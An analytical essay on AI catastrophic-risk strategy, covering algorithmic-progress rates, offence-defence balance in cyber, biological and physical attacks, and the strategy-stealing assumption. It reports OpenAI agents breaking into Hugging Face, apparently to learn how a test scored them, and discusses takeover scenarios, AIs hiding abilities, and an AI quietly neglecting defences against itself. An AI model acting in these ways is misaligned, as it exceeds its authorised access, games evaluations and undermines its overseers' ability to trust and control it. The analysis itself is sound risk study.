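*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between three- and fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold.

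The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first, longest stage of training. MIRI's estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages. It tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least computing power so far, which is closer to what a developer trying to catch up does. It also fits trend lines to very few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own views, notes that this method can produce absurd results, including a 30,000-fold improvement a year at one level of ability. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold. After weighing the other evidence, MIRI expects about a twentyfold improvement in the following year, with an even wider range.

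Suppose the first AI able to kill everyone takes 10²⁷ operations to train. Nobody knows the real number. This figure is about twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The table shows the training requirement over five years if it falls threefold or tenfold a year. It also shows how many chips could do the training in three months if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the practical speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

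| Years later | Operations at 3× a year | Chips | Operations at 10× a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 10²⁷ | 320,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 110,000 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 36,000 | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 10²² | 3 |

At the slower rate, a project that only a few companies could attempt would, in five years, take about as much computing power as training DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2025. At the faster rate, it would take a fifth of the computing power that the Chinese start-up Baichuan used to train a small model in 2023, and a determined hobbyist could do it. A treaty that capped the computing power of training runs would have to lower the cap at the same pace.

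By the same arithmetic, a rival with a hundredth of the leader's computing power reaches the level after ln 100 / ln *g* years, which is 4.2 years if *g* is 3 and two years if *g* is 10. The wait is shorter if the rival is also buying chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. A rival that expanded at that rate would need 1.8 years if *g* is 3 and 1.2 years if *g* is 10. So Yudkowsky's two years is reasonable even for developers with one per cent of the leader's resources, provided that these trends continue and the rival has access to the same ideas.

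### What holds followers back

There is good reason to doubt that the trends apply to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the gain they could explain came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale, chiefly the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Their LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

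If Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. The yearly rates above would also be a poor guide to the future, because some of the measured gain came from running old inventions on more chips. A follower aiming at a fixed target already has the transformer, so the computing power they need would fall only if someone finds something new. But Gundlach and colleagues trained only very small models and extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude. The Epoch AI newsletter also attributes much of the recent gain to better training data, which their experiments hardly test.

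Frontier training also gets more expensive every year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that a developer who never bought another chip would improve by about 0.3. That developer would take almost two years to match one year of the leaders' progress. The slower pace helps the leader stay ahead more than it protects everyone else, because the developer with the old chips still eventually passes the dangerous level.

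Graphics chips are common, but the enormous clusters that a frontier model needs are rare. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most of those that AI developers buy. A few governments could therefore keep a rival from assembling 320,000 chips. Blocking access to 1,300 would be much harder, and blocking access to three would be hopeless, so the bottleneck gives governments effective control for a few years at the slower rate and perhaps two years at the faster one.

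The leader could also keep its weights and methods secret. This would hurt followers who rely on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Epoch AI newsletter describes an early example in which the copy kept 97 per cent of the original's ability for 3 per cent of the computing power. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a leader who sold no access to its best system would close off this route. Followers' fast progress in recent years has probably depended partly on companies selling access to models that a more cautious leader would keep to itself.

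Secrecy does much less to slow rivals who can work out the methods themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI don't publish the weights of their best models or most of their methods. Yet when Ho and colleagues compared the top ten models in late 2025, all were within about four months of progress of one another. A leader that guarded its weights perfectly might keep hobbyists and smaller companies from building comparable models for years, but probably not the second-richest laboratory.

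### Whether the lag would survive a fast takeoff

All these lags were measured during a period of fairly steady progress, on tests written for models much weaker than a superintelligence. They are evidence about how ideas, staff and chips move between companies, and that movement will probably still matter. But they don't rule out that the last step depends on a discovery that one laboratory makes and nobody else can reproduce. A developer might also run a dangerous system internally for months before any outsider could test it.

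A fast takeoff, which Dewey worried about in 2015, might greatly widen the leader's margin. At the present rate, four months of progress is about 0.18 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. If the leader's AI did the research and progress ran ten times as fast, four months would bring about 1.8 units, considerably more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Epoch AI newsletter considers a takeoff driven by software alone unlikely, because large gains seem to need more computing power as well as more ideas. It still gives about a 15 per cent chance that AI research, once automated, would make training 100,000 times more efficient within a year.

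A fast takeoff widens the leader's advantage in ability but doesn't by itself lengthen its lead in time. A rival that is four months behind when the takeoff begins can start its own four months later and pass the dangerous level about four months after the leader did. The delay grows only if something keeps the rival from following the same path, such as too few chips or interference by the leader. A fast takeoff is therefore good news mainly for someone who wants the leader to stop its rivals, since the leader would have a few months in which it could overpower them. It gives no reason to think that rivals would be harmless if everyone left them alone.

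### Whether followers will be careless

People usually argue about how fast capability spreads and assume that the followers will be careless. Open-weight developers give some grounds for this assumption. AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses control over access, and with it the ability to monitor users and ban abusers. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to undo. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, the testers simply asked again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot, helped the British and American institutes with attacks without refusing. Official oversight can miss these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework that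 reviews some closed models for cyber risk and reportedly leaves out open ones.

This evidence is about people misusing a model that follows instructions, while the third premise is about developers whose model has the wrong goals. A company could be lax about misuse but careful about its model's goals, if only because a model that doesn't follow instructions is bad for business.

Safety methods can spread as capabilities do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer, began largely as alignment research. Almost every developer now uses some version of it, including those with little interest in alignment, because it makes a chatbot more useful. If the method that aligns a superintelligence also improves the product, developers behind the leader will adopt it without needing persuasion. They might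 even have it before they need it, because if the leader publishes the method on reaching the dangerous level, they can learn it before they reach that level themselves.

An alignment method that needs much more computing power can delay the developer who uses it. If the method doubles the computing power needed, a developer with a fixed number of chips must wait for efficiency to double, which takes about eight months if efficiency triples each year and just under four if it grows tenfold. Where leads are only a few months long, a developer who used the method would probably lose first place, and everyone in the race would know it. A method that needs a tenth more computing power causes a delay of a month at most. Alignment research could therefore weaken the case for stopping rivals by reducing the computing power that known methods need, even if it discovered nothing new. The time needed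 for safety research is harder to reduce. Gan's scenario requires at least 17 months of it, and no leader has a lead that long on any of the measures above.

Developers who think they don't need a safety method may skip it even if it is free. If each developer independently has a one-in-ten chance of skipping it, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five developers and 99.5 per cent with fifty. More developers can try to build dangerous AI as it gets easier to build, so the third premise gets stronger with time unless a law, or something else besides goodwill, makes them use the method. Secrecy makes this worse. Human feedback improved both alignment and capability, and if later methods do the same, a leader that hides its methods to slow its rivals will also keep those rivals from using them to become safer.

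### The danger from the leader

The leader reaches the dangerous level first, so it makes the first critical try. Stopping every rival does not help that try succeed. In the earlier illustration, stopping the one reckless developer still left a ten-year risk of 18 per cent, all of it from the careful developers. Being among the leaders also doesn't prove that a developer is careful, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

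Yudkowsky acknowledges that even a safe AGI doing something pivotal would have to be able to kill everyone, and he compares such a system to a nuclear core that melts down unless its operators actively maintain the design.

Stopping rivals could still help the leader indirectly, because a laboratory without competitors could take Gan's 17 months. But a leader that plans to stop its rivals with its own AI has to run that AI at a dangerous level before they catch up. On current measurements, that leaves it a few months to make sure the system is safe. Governments could remove that deadline by stopping everyone, including the leader.

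## Whether protective measures could hold

Careless followers would matter much less if people could survive an AI that goes wrong. The fourth premise is that people couldn't, and in the simple model, defence alone would have to stop about 199 out of 200 hostile AIs. Yudkowsky supports the premise mainly with his story of microscopic machines, so a fair test also needs evidence about more ordinary kinds of attack.

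### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with how hard it is to prevent or absorb that harm. Strategists first used the idea to discuss the conquest of territory, and often expressed it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that a fixed ratio assumes $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million, which may be false because the balance can change when both sides spend more.

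They describe a contest by a function *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who invests *D*. To see how the balance scales, they increase *A* and *D* at a fixed ratio and check whether the attacker does better or worse. Their simplest example is a border wall. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, but doubling the wall's length closes the gap.

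Their model of cyberattacks works in a similar way. A defender's software contains *N* security holes, and each side searches for them at random. A hole is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too. If effort is measured by the number of holes a side expects to find, the attacker can expect to end up with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

useful holes, as long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*. The table gives the result for software with 100 holes when both sides make the same effort. The last column adds a complication that is not in their model, which is that one fix in ten never reaches the machine under attack.

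| Holes each side finds | Useful to the attacker if every fix arrives | Useful if one fix in ten never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 17.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

When both sides put in more effort, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. AI that finds holes automatically increases the effort on both sides, so it could make software less safe for some years and then much safer. An article in War on the Rocks describes the end of this process, when the defender has found every hole and the attacker has nothing left to exploit. But in the last column, the attacker still has ten holes after the defender has found all hundred, and more searching doesn't help.

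Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce the pattern: (1) a defender who fully covers a point can hold it; (2) with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point; (3) at lower levels of investment, some points are exposed; and (4) the attacker must get through at one or more points to succeed overall. The second condition is the most likely to fail. It probably fails for missile defence, where interceptors miss and get in one another's way. If a defender fires one interceptor at each missile and nine in ten hit, one missile out of 10 gets through, and 100 out of 1,000. To let only one of the 1,000 through, the defender would need three interceptors per missile. In this case, growth on both sides simply favours the attacker.

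Whether better technology will eventually favour defence depends on whether the defender can cover every point of attack, and that differs between computers, germs and missiles.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The claim that people can make some technologies safe only by restricting them predates the current argument about AI. Its best-known general form is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

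Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, since others would have rediscovered it, and no government could have collected all the glass. A few people in every large population would have used the method and destroyed many cities. People escaped this only because bombs turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make.

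Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably cooperate when their own security is at stake or stop small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

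Bostrom considers a vulnerability closed once people have a practical way to prevent unacceptable damage from the dangerous technology. He recommends speeding up protective inventions and slowing down dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. But he thinks this can't be a general solution, because some technologies may always favor destruction over protection, however far both advance. Threats of punishment don't deter the "apocalyptic residual", his term for people who would cause mass destruction even at great harm to themselves. Halving that group might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether the next civilization-destroying technology would need a thousand such people or one. That leaves both policing good enough to stop almost anyone in time and governance strong enough to bind states.

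The glass-and-battery story fits AI poorly, since the careless developer in Yudkowsky's argument doesn't want to destroy anything. AI fits better with another of Bostrom's types, in which people devastate civilisation by accident because they haven't understood a technology's danger. Bostrom remarks, without mentioning AI, that caution by the first developer of such a technology helps only if a rush of incautious developers doesn't follow, which is also Yudkowsky's point about rivals.

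The hypothesis is a respectable precedent for the fourth premise but gives it only limited support. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also counts as devastation the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of at least half the world's output for more than a decade, so a world could be vulnerable in this sense without containing any technology able to kill everyone.

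### The case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of Bostrom's worry but rejects his remedy. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means building technologies that favour defence without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger. In his view, militaries are the most likely to build a catastrophic superintelligence, and a government that passes safety rules will by default exempt its own military.

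Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air. Within a day of the virus being identified, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Two months later the disease is gone, without any need for mandates.

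In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which systems get built becomes harder as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given capability does once it has spread. The measures they describe avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards, and are meant to complement controls on AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, preferring resilience to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. They expect nonproliferation to be hard to enforce and fear that it would create a single point of failure, since people who relied on it would have prepared no other protection.

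This is a good argument against relying on secrecy and export controls alone. Its weakness is that people usually build resilience by surviving failures, and anyone who accepts the first premise, that one failure is fatal, can't count on adapting afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and they are sceptical that it will escape human control in the way MIRI expects.

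Some historical evidence suggests that protective measures could keep up with new threats. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of assassination. In the nineteenth century, guns were inaccurate at long range, so a president's killer had to get close. Cheap, accurate rifles would have made assassination far more common if bodyguards hadn't changed how they worked. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues more broadly that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes, because the rate at which people die in conflicts shows no clear long-run trend even though weapons have changed enormously. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that this trend is less reassuring because deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. For example, no one can stop a large nuclear missile attack, yet few people have died in nuclear war because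 governments chose not to start one.

People may also fail to build defences that they could build. Yudkowsky makes this point in a discussion of Buterin's views that Kokotajlo (2025) opened in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. (Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, and *AI 2027* is its scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.) If defensive AI always stays ahead of destructive AI, Yudkowsky asks, where is the AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged? He adds that even Covid did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest massively in defences. Two examples don't establish a rule, but Buterin's approach ought to have worked quickly in cases like these.

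Buterin says the objection he found most compelling was that there may not be enough time to build all these defences. People could build them if strong AI were fifty years away, but if AGI were three years away and superintelligence three years after that, they would also have to slow down the dangerous work. His first answer is liability, so that users, and perhaps developers, pay for harm their AI does. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Since such a cut is a form of prevention, Buterin, a leading advocate of defence, isn't claiming that defence alone would be enough if superintelligence came soon.

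### Whether every domain must hold at once

MIRI's fullest reply to Buterin is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Barnett and Scher list successful defence among the conceivable good outcomes, but they wouldn't rely on it because defensive technology would have to arrive quickly and work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction that AI makes available. Some of these weapons, above all biological ones, look much easier to make than to stop. Threats of retaliation would not deter suicidal terrorists, so if the capability spread to them, the defender would have to block each kind of attack.

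In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that AI often favours offence but draw a different conclusion about what governments should do. They would let technologies that favour defence spread freely and restrict those that favour offence and can cause a catastrophe. Their main examples of the latter are engineered germs and attacks on critical infrastructure.

If one successful attack in any domain would be fatal, requiring defenses to hold in every domain is as demanding as Barnett and Scher say. Suppose a hostile AI can attack through computers, germs and physical force, and tries all three. Each route can have only about a one-in-600 chance of success if the AI's overall chance of winning is to stay at one in 200. A fourth route that nobody had thought of, with a one-in-ten chance of success, would raise the overall chance to just over one in ten.

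But the odds can also favour the defenders, because killing everyone probably takes several steps, and an AI that fails at any of them fails altogether. It might have to escape its developer's control, obtain materials, make a weapon, release it before anyone reacts, and then deal with the survivors. Even if independent defences stop each of these five steps only two times in three, the AI would succeed about once in 243 attempts, which is already better than the target.

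The dispute is therefore partly about which of these pictures fits. The first fits terrorism, because a single regional blackout or epidemic is a disaster. The second is closer for extinction, at least if the AI needs to complete every step. Barnett and Scher worry about both terrorism and extinction, and some of their argument concerns catastrophes short of extinction. The second picture also assumes that the steps are independent, but an AI that persuades its developer to trust it may pass several at once.

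Barnett and Scher also mention ways to improve the odds, such as strict control over the supply chains of dangerous technologies and monitoring of companies that make DNA to order. These measures restrict biology but leave everyone free to build AI. Defence in the sense that matters here can therefore include a good deal of policing, as long as it isn't aimed at AI developers.

### Cyberattack

To prevent a cyberattack, the defender has to find security holes before the attacker does, write fixes, and install them on every machine that matters. When this fails, the defender has to notice the intrusion, identify the attacker, and shut them out.

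AI helps most with finding security holes and writing patches. Installing the patches is slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "patch lag" in power grids, water systems and other infrastructure, where known holes can stay open for years or decades. This can happen because operators can't stop the equipment to update it, the company that wrote the software has gone out of business, or the machine works only with an old version of other software. Software that updates itself often, such as Chrome, has much less of this problem.

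AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. If the developers of a new closed model let defenders use it first, the defenders have about that long to find and close holes before anybody with enough chips can search for the same ones. That is plenty of time for a browser but nowhere near enough for a power station with a twenty-year-old control system, where the practical defence is to disconnect or replace the machine. Buterin suggests making owners liable for the catastrophe that follows if an AI takes over their equipment, which would give them a reason to pay for these measures.

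The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of how long the later tasks take. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and on the 20th OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out. So Hugging Face knew about the attack within five days of its start, but OpenAI apparently took nine days to learn of its own role. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 700 agents that took part.

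Nine days is fast by the standards of human espionage but slow given how much software can do in that time. OpenAI could at least move to contain the agents once it had identified them. If they had copied themselves onto machines that no developer controlled, finding out where they came from would have helped much less. But these agents were not trying to hurt anyone. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be seeking information about how a test was scoring them. An AI that wanted to do harm might have been noticed sooner because it caused more damage, or later because it hid better, and this incident is not enough to tell which.

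Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, could in principle remove whole classes of security vulnerabilities. That could make it feasible to reach the end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where further investment favours defenders. Without formal verification, the evidence suggests that defenders of modern software may gain the advantage over the course of a decade, while old infrastructure stays exposed for most of that time.

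### Biological attack

Defenders against an engineered epidemic have to respond to the specific germ by noticing the outbreak, identifying the cause, developing a test and a vaccine, and making and delivering billions of doses. They also have to make it harder for any germ to pass between people.

Developing a vaccine against a specific germ is slow. During Covid, about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first approvals of fully tested vaccines, and most of the world's population waited longer. An epidemic that starts with a thousand infections and doubles every four days reaches about 33 million in two months. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that people would have to manufacture a cure while the weapon copied itself, and note that many viruses still have no cure. An attacker could also release several germs at once. Each would need its own vaccine,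 so the defender can never cover every point of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's second condition fails here.

For the general job it might hold. A filter that removes particles from the air works on a germ nobody has seen before, and the number of crowded rooms is large but finite. Whether it would be enough depends on how contagious the germ is. Let *R* be the number of people whom each infected person would infect if nobody did anything. If filters cut transmission by a share *f*, and a share *c* of people take precautions that reduce what remains by a share *e*, the epidemic shrinks when

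*R* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *ce*) < 1.

If *c* is Buterin's 60 per cent, filters halve transmission and precautions are 80 per cent effective, the product of the last two factors is 0.26. That is enough to stop a disease with an *R* below about 3.8, which would have included the first strain of Covid. Stopping a disease as contagious as measles, with an *R* of around 15, would require filters that removed about 87 per cent of transmission. Such filtering is expensive but doesn't require exotic technology. It does nothing against germs that spread through food, water or insects.

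The evidence from 2025 about attackers' capabilities is worrying, and the evidence that defences are improving is thin. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some leading AI systems without safeguards already outperform experts on many tests of virology. Such tests measure knowledge, but making a weapon also takes laboratory skill, materials and some luck. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, but could have done far more harm with expert help. On defence, Buterin reports progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition of the value of clean indoor air, though this recognition doesn't mean that the necessary equipment has been installed. He also notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. He presents this as a failing of central authority, but it also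 shows that the world can use the wrong defence for years.

Even an epidemic that got past all of this might not kill everyone. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that if people have AI's help too, biological doom is far from the certainty that the AI Futures Project's scenario presents. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He expects events to be less "clean" than the scenario, perhaps a messy war instead of a single decisive strike, but he still thinks humanity's position would be grim because the AI would by then have the trust of its developer and the American government. Survivors could also keep the human race going only if the AI left them alone afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that cripples humanity with germs and then takes as many decades as it likes to rebuild under its own control.

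### Physical attack

Physical attacks range from sabotage to war, and each requires a different defence. The most immediate danger is a cyberattack with physical effects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how hacked equipment could burn out the large transformers that power grids depend on, which can take years to replace. The defence is ordinary preparation: spare transformers, manual controls, and enough stored food and fuel to last through the repairs. A country could buy most of this in advance, and it would also help after a storm.

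Attempts to defend against nuclear missiles by shooting them down have so far failed. The United States invested heavily in the Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s but did not come close to building a reliable shield. People therefore have to prevent an AI from launching missiles by keeping computers it might control out of the chain of command. This is more promising than interception because there are few launch systems and their owners already guard them closely.

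Drones may favor the defender more than missiles do. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that growing swarms would help attackers at first. But defensive drones, unlike interceptors, can hover, coordinate and take on several opponents in turn, so enough of them might eventually fill the air around a target. They call this plausible but far from certain. This defense also covers only a single target, such as a warship, and protecting every town the same way would be harder.

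To replace people altogether, an AI would need machines to do their work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could take over humanoid robots, which several companies are now developing. While there are few such robots, people could switch them off or lock them up, so this danger is still small. An AI with the microscopic machines Yudkowsky describes would not need robots, but no one can test a defence against these machines because nobody has built one or knows whether it is possible.

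Speed is the main question for physical defence, because factories have to make the filters, spares and drones. Buterin is responding to a scenario in which AI turns forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can do that, the second-strongest can surely install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by the same date. His argument works only if the second-strongest AI is on humanity's side and free to act, and Kokotajlo doubts both.

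### From human attackers to a superintelligence

Nearly all the evidence above comes from contests between people, or from AIs no more capable than skilled people at the tasks concerned. Garfinkel and Dafoe's account of how technology alters the balance between attack and defence helps show what might change. Technology can increase the amount each side invests, change how much a given investment achieves, or create a new form of conflict. Their finding that growth eventually favours defence in some contests applies only to the first. Their model would cover a superintelligence that merely searched for software holes a thousand times faster, but not one that invented a kind of attack with no existing defence.

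Buterin argues that each of the AI's likely tools (biology, hacking and persuasion) might fail. Abram Demski, a researcher who took part in the discussion of Buterin's reply, answers that a superintelligence would probably choose a method better than any that people can describe in advance. This answer is somewhat unsatisfying, since no defence could ever meet it. But it is also hard to dismiss, because a much more capable opponent can win in ways the defender hasn't prepared for, as a grandmaster would against a weak chess player who had studied three openings.

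Few people have had both the ability to build the worst weapons and the desire to kill everybody. This is much of the reason the world has been safe, and filters and guards have contributed comparatively little. A misaligned superintelligence would be highly capable and might be impossible to deter, so the low rate of catastrophic terrorism so far is weak evidence of how well existing defences would hold against it.

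By the time a superintelligence exists, people may be relying on AI to design their defences, and the AI they ask may be the one they need protection from. This further problem has no close parallel among human attackers. Kokotajlo imagines the AI funding many impressive defensive projects and quietly neglecting the few that would stop it. Tom Davidson, another participant, suggests asking the AI for the fifty best lines of defence, having human experts draw up a separate list, and treating any good idea the AI left out as a warning. Kokotajlo expects that the developer's staff would never agree on whether an omission was sinister, just as outsiders can't agree on whether an AI company's neglect of some reform shows bad faith. Lukas Finnveden, also in the discussion, thinks the check could have a substantial effect if the whole company took it seriously. Kokotajlo accepts that this would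 differ from the situation he had in mind, in which the company's leaders trust the AI.

Some defences avoid this difficulty because they rely on physics and were in place before the AI existed. A germ still has to reach someone's lungs, however clever its designer, and a machine that isn't connected to a network is harder to take over. Such measures wouldn't make a superintelligence harmless, but they raise the level of ability an AI needs to kill everyone, so the weakest AIs that could succeed against today's defences would fail.

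Protective measures are useful even if the fourth premise is true, because they could delay dangerous AI. Suppose that air filters, patched software and monitored DNA orders together meant that a dangerous AI took ten times as much computing power to train. If that requirement then fell three- to tenfold a year, a developer with a fixed number of chips would reach the dangerous level about one to two years later than otherwise. The factor of ten is a guess, because nobody knows how to calculate how much these measures would raise the requirement. Buterin hopes to get the same delay by switching off most of the world's AI chips, but protective measures don't require anyone to agree to stop developing AI.

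## Whether safe AI with a head start could contain unsafe AI

A head start could let defenders contain unsafe AI even if they would lose to it at equal strength. If careful developers build most of the world's advanced AIs, and build them first, those AIs can look for intruders, patch software and design vaccines with far more computing power than a misaligned AI could gather. An AI able to kill everyone in today's world might then do only limited damage before it was stopped. Someone who holds this view can accept that the ability to build dangerous AI will spread and that some developers will be careless with it, and still deny that anyone has to stop them.

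### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known argument for this view is named after the strategy-stealing argument in game theory. In some board games, such as Hex, an extra piece never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't require knowing what the strategy would have been, only that the first player could copy it.

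In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies the idea to AI. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money or computing power. Christiano says in the discussion of his essay that he meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument.

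Suppose a misaligned AI controls 10 units of computing power, and people with safe AIs control 90. The misaligned AI finds it can double its holdings every year by selling its services and buying chips. The people can split into nine groups with 10 units each, and each group can do the same. If they all do, then after three years the AI has 80 units and the people have 720, so the AI still has only a tenth of the total.

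If people copy the strategy badly and grow by only 50 per cent a year, the AI overtakes them in the eighth year. A ninefold advantage therefore protects people indefinitely against an AI that grows no faster than they do, but only temporarily against one that grows faster.

### Where copying fails

Much of Christiano's essay is about ways the assumption could be false. The most basic way is that alignment may be hard. People can copy an AI's strategy only if they have AIs of similar ability that will carry it out for them. If aligning those AIs takes years, or makes them weaker, people will fall behind. The AIs also have to stay aligned as each generation helps design the next, or people's 90 units will gradually pass to systems that no longer serve them.

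People are also more fragile than software. They need clean air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while an AI can keep copies of itself anywhere with electricity. An AI could therefore gain by poisoning the world's farmland, while people would gain nothing by doing the same. People can also be persuaded. An AI that convinced the owners of 40 units to trust it would hold half the total without fighting.

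Christiano also allows that an unaligned AI may be more reckless with the world as a whole, and that unaligned AIs may coordinate better than people do. People also want many things besides influence over the distant future. If they spend nine-tenths of their 90 units on medicine, films and schooling, they invest only 9, less than the AI's 10. Christiano thinks this gives the AI a one-time advantage but doesn't affect the rest of the argument. In comments on the essay, Wei Dai answers that a one-time advantage could still deprive people of much of the universe's potential value.

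Wei Dai's main objection is that a safe AI defers to its owner, whose mistakes a misaligned AI can exploit. The owner may also fail to understand a subtle strategy and so be unable to copy it. Christiano replies that the owner can give a very general order, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", instead of telling the AI to start a car company. The owner then probably doesn't need to understand the strategy, since the AI works out the details. But that order is dangerous to give to a slightly misaligned AI, so people could use the method safely only if they had already solved most of the alignment problem.

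Wei Dai adds that if the assumption is false and too hard to make true, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to stop unaligned AIs from arising, or to get the world's governments to prevent them together. Both are forms of prevention, so anyone who rejects prevention needs the assumption, or something like it, to hold.

### Using a lead for many small things

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin*, calls the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. In Christiano's view, aligned AIs can lower the risk without any single decisive act, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Free energy means easy opportunities, such as unpatched software, idle chips and profitable work that nobody is doing. If safe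 AIs have already taken most of these opportunities, an unaligned AI that arrives later has few left to exploit.

Containing unsafe AI this way relies on AI improving gradually. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that conceals its abilities until it can build microscopic machines. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against AIs that hold back, so people will see slightly less impressive systems first. He argues that by the time an AI could overpower everyone with such machines, earlier AIs will have either killed people by more ordinary means or radically advanced human research. He also expects that any AI able to double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up alignment research. He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, there is no obvious reason to think AIs will.

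Christiano also has a political objection. A laboratory with enough hard power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks the chance of winning such restrictions through ordinary political influence is much higher than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chance of survival.

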